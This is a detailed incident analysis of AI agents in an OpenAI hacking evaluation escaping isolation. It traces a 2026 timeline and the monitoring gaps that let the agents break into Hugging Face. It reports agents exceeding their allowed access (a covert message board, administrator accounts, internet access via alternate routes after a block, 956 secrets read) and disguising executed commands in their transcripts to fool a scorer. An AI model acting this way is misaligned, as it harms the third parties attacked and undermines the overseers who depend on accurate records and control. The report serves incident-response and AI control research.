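Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion using leading commercial models over the internet. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

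Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials it referred to, inside the company. The disclosure recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. It doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the team, but selecting and setting up a model during an intrusion takes time away from the response. A company without suitable hardware would also have to arrange some in advance.

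The analysis didn't reveal who was behind the attack, and Hugging Face reported the incident to the police. On 16 July, it still didn't know which model the intruder had used, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. OpenAI provided the answer four days later.

### May: a team notices the message board

OpenAI's records contain much earlier signs. Its agents could install approved software from an internal package server. Although they were supposed to work in isolation, they began to leave files for each other on the server and use it as a message board. In the first message, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task.

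Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any response. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology assembled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June with access to the same server and the messages on it. This appears to be the model that later drove the intrusion.

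The accounts differ on when agents first wrote to the server. Willison's chronology starts with a failed task on 8 May, during which an agent discovered it could save files there. The event table in OpenAI's technical report dates the first known file to 20 April, more than a month before the team's observation. OpenAI could establish that date because the server's records still existed, although no one had examined them for this purpose. The records wouldn't have identified the agent, because many research workloads shared one credential for the server.

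### June and July: an alert, then an outage

On 27 June a security monitoring tool reported a port sweep in OpenAI's research network. In a port sweep, a program contacts many machines or ports to find out which services respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

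OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. A port sweep may have looked like part of the exercise, because the evaluation was meant to test hacking skills. The sensor had worked and the responders had found the right cause, but they misjudged its importance. Agents had already held administrator rights on the server since 20:15 UTC on 26 June.

The next signal came late on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the package server. A monitoring system raised an alert about the outage on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes. They took the server offline, kept its storage for later examination and revoked the agents' credentials. This was nine days after the agents had become administrators, and the responders noticed only because the server had stopped working.

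OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the security flaw to the software's developer and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI had dealt with the server that the agents compromised, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same incentive to find another way out.

### Why the early signals led nowhere

OpenAI's main explanation is that information didn't reach the people making decisions. One team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had identified it in June, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July weren't aware of the board or its significance. OpenAI also notes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. For example, an agent that leaves notes on a server might concern the researchers who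 train it, the security staff who run the server, or both.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some of the missed signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should have". The stronger wording is easier to defend because the responders on 27 June already knew that the agents were communicating and reaching other parts of the network.

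No outsider has checked this part of the account. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's investigation process was outside their remit. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their findings. They state that, apart from cases noted in their text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

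### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI's technical report mentions no alert between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the morning of 19 July, though there was a lot of activity to detect. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

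On 9 July, OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found another route. The report doesn't mention anyone reacting to the block. A blocked connection from an agent that is supposed to stay offline is a strong signal, because routine work gives it little reason to try, so the attempt is worth investigating even though it failed.

OpenAI's best monitors for such behaviour did not cover the evaluations in this incident. These monitors used language models to check the chain of thought of OpenAI's models, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The production safeguards against dangerous cyber activity were also off, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

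### The alert of 19 July

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a security monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led to action. The tool had flagged unusual identity-related API calls by roles belonging to the package server. Cloud audit logs record such calls, but OpenAI doesn't say which records the tool used. Responders linked the calls to ExploitGym and began to stop its runs that evening.

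| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine in a cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the administrator account |

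The first recorded step to stop the agents came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the agents did much of the damage during that time. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, but OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them to interfere with the sensors.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. Finding every copy of the models took longer. OpenAI reported that the affected model family's workloads had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

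### How OpenAI connected the two incidents

The activity behind the 19 July alert targeted OpenAI's own systems and was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Some of it came from a different model. OpenAI therefore discovered its role in the Hugging Face intrusion through a different incident, six days after the intrusion ended.

By then, OpenAI had already asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion disclosed on 16 July had affected its data. Willison's chronology dates this contact to 16 July, while the technical report gives 17 July. Neither company knew at that point that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

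On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison, in a shorter account, writes that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, without limiting this to two. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account during its investigation. The credentials, server name and storage account were exact identifiers that now linked the two incidents. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on 21 July.

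Each company had held part of the evidence for days. Hugging Face had the server's name, but that alone didn't establish that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. Until the second incident, OpenAI had no reason to search its agents' records for Hugging Face's credentials.

### Monitors that might have helped

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the model that reviews risky tool calls in OpenAI's coding product would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Elastic says its existing detection rules target the types of behaviour in the intrusion.

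All of these claims rely on hindsight. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Elastic sells the rules it recommends. Paging staff also helps only if they act, and OpenAI's staff had received a valid alert two weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI's new procedure addresses that problem more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the same limits had applied to the alert of 19 July, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. What would have happened on 27 June is harder to predict, because responders who believed that a port sweep was part of the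 exercise might have called the alert a false alarm.

OpenAI also plans to put more sensors on individual machines, set up decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatically test whether its controls still work.

### Commands that differed from the transcript

Reviewing an agent's records may not reveal what it did, because the records can be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made one command appear in a transcript while another ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would examine their transcripts, so they looked for ways to disguise their actions.

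OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the log preserved the text of each tool call and the substitution happened later, on the machine where the command ran. Comparing the logged tool calls with a kernel sensor's record of the programs that started could then reveal the mismatch.

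In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, and their reasoning didn't mention deceiving people. For an investigator, the effect on the transcript is the same as if the agents had meant to deceive people.

### From action to response

The table lists the delays that the published accounts allow one to calculate or estimate.

| Action | First signal | First human response | Delay |
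|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages on the package server, from 12 May | An OpenAI team's observation, around 26 May | None described | About two weeks until someone noticed |
| Agents sweep OpenAI's research network | Monitoring alert, 27 June | Responders find the cause but let the run continue | Start of the sweep not published |
| Agents gain administrator rights on the server, 26 June | Outage alert, 5 July | Responders take the server offline, 5 July | Nine days |
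| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | Related signals in Hugging Face's telemetry | Hugging Face responds, probably from 13 July | Probably at least 43 hours |
| The same intrusion, as seen by OpenAI | Alert about other activity, 19 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | Nine days |
| Agents misuse the server's roles, 19 July | Monitoring alert, 12:03 | Responders begin to stop the runs, 17:37 | More than five and a half hours after the alert |

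OpenAI had more trouble giving signals enough attention than collecting them. People there saw relevant signals in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but each time the evaluations continued or resumed within days. More sensors would have given the same people more signals to judge. Collection still mattered, because OpenAI got no alert during the intrusion itself as the evaluations were unmonitored, and Hugging Face's detailed timeline depended on logs from outside its own systems.

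The table can't include actions that nobody has noticed, so it probably makes detection look faster and more reliable than it is. OpenAI found some of the earlier behaviour only because the incident led it to search millions of recorded runs, which a company without such an incident may never do. The search revealed other cases of agents probing their surroundings and communicating without permission during training. Both behaviours had become more frequent or more serious as training went on.
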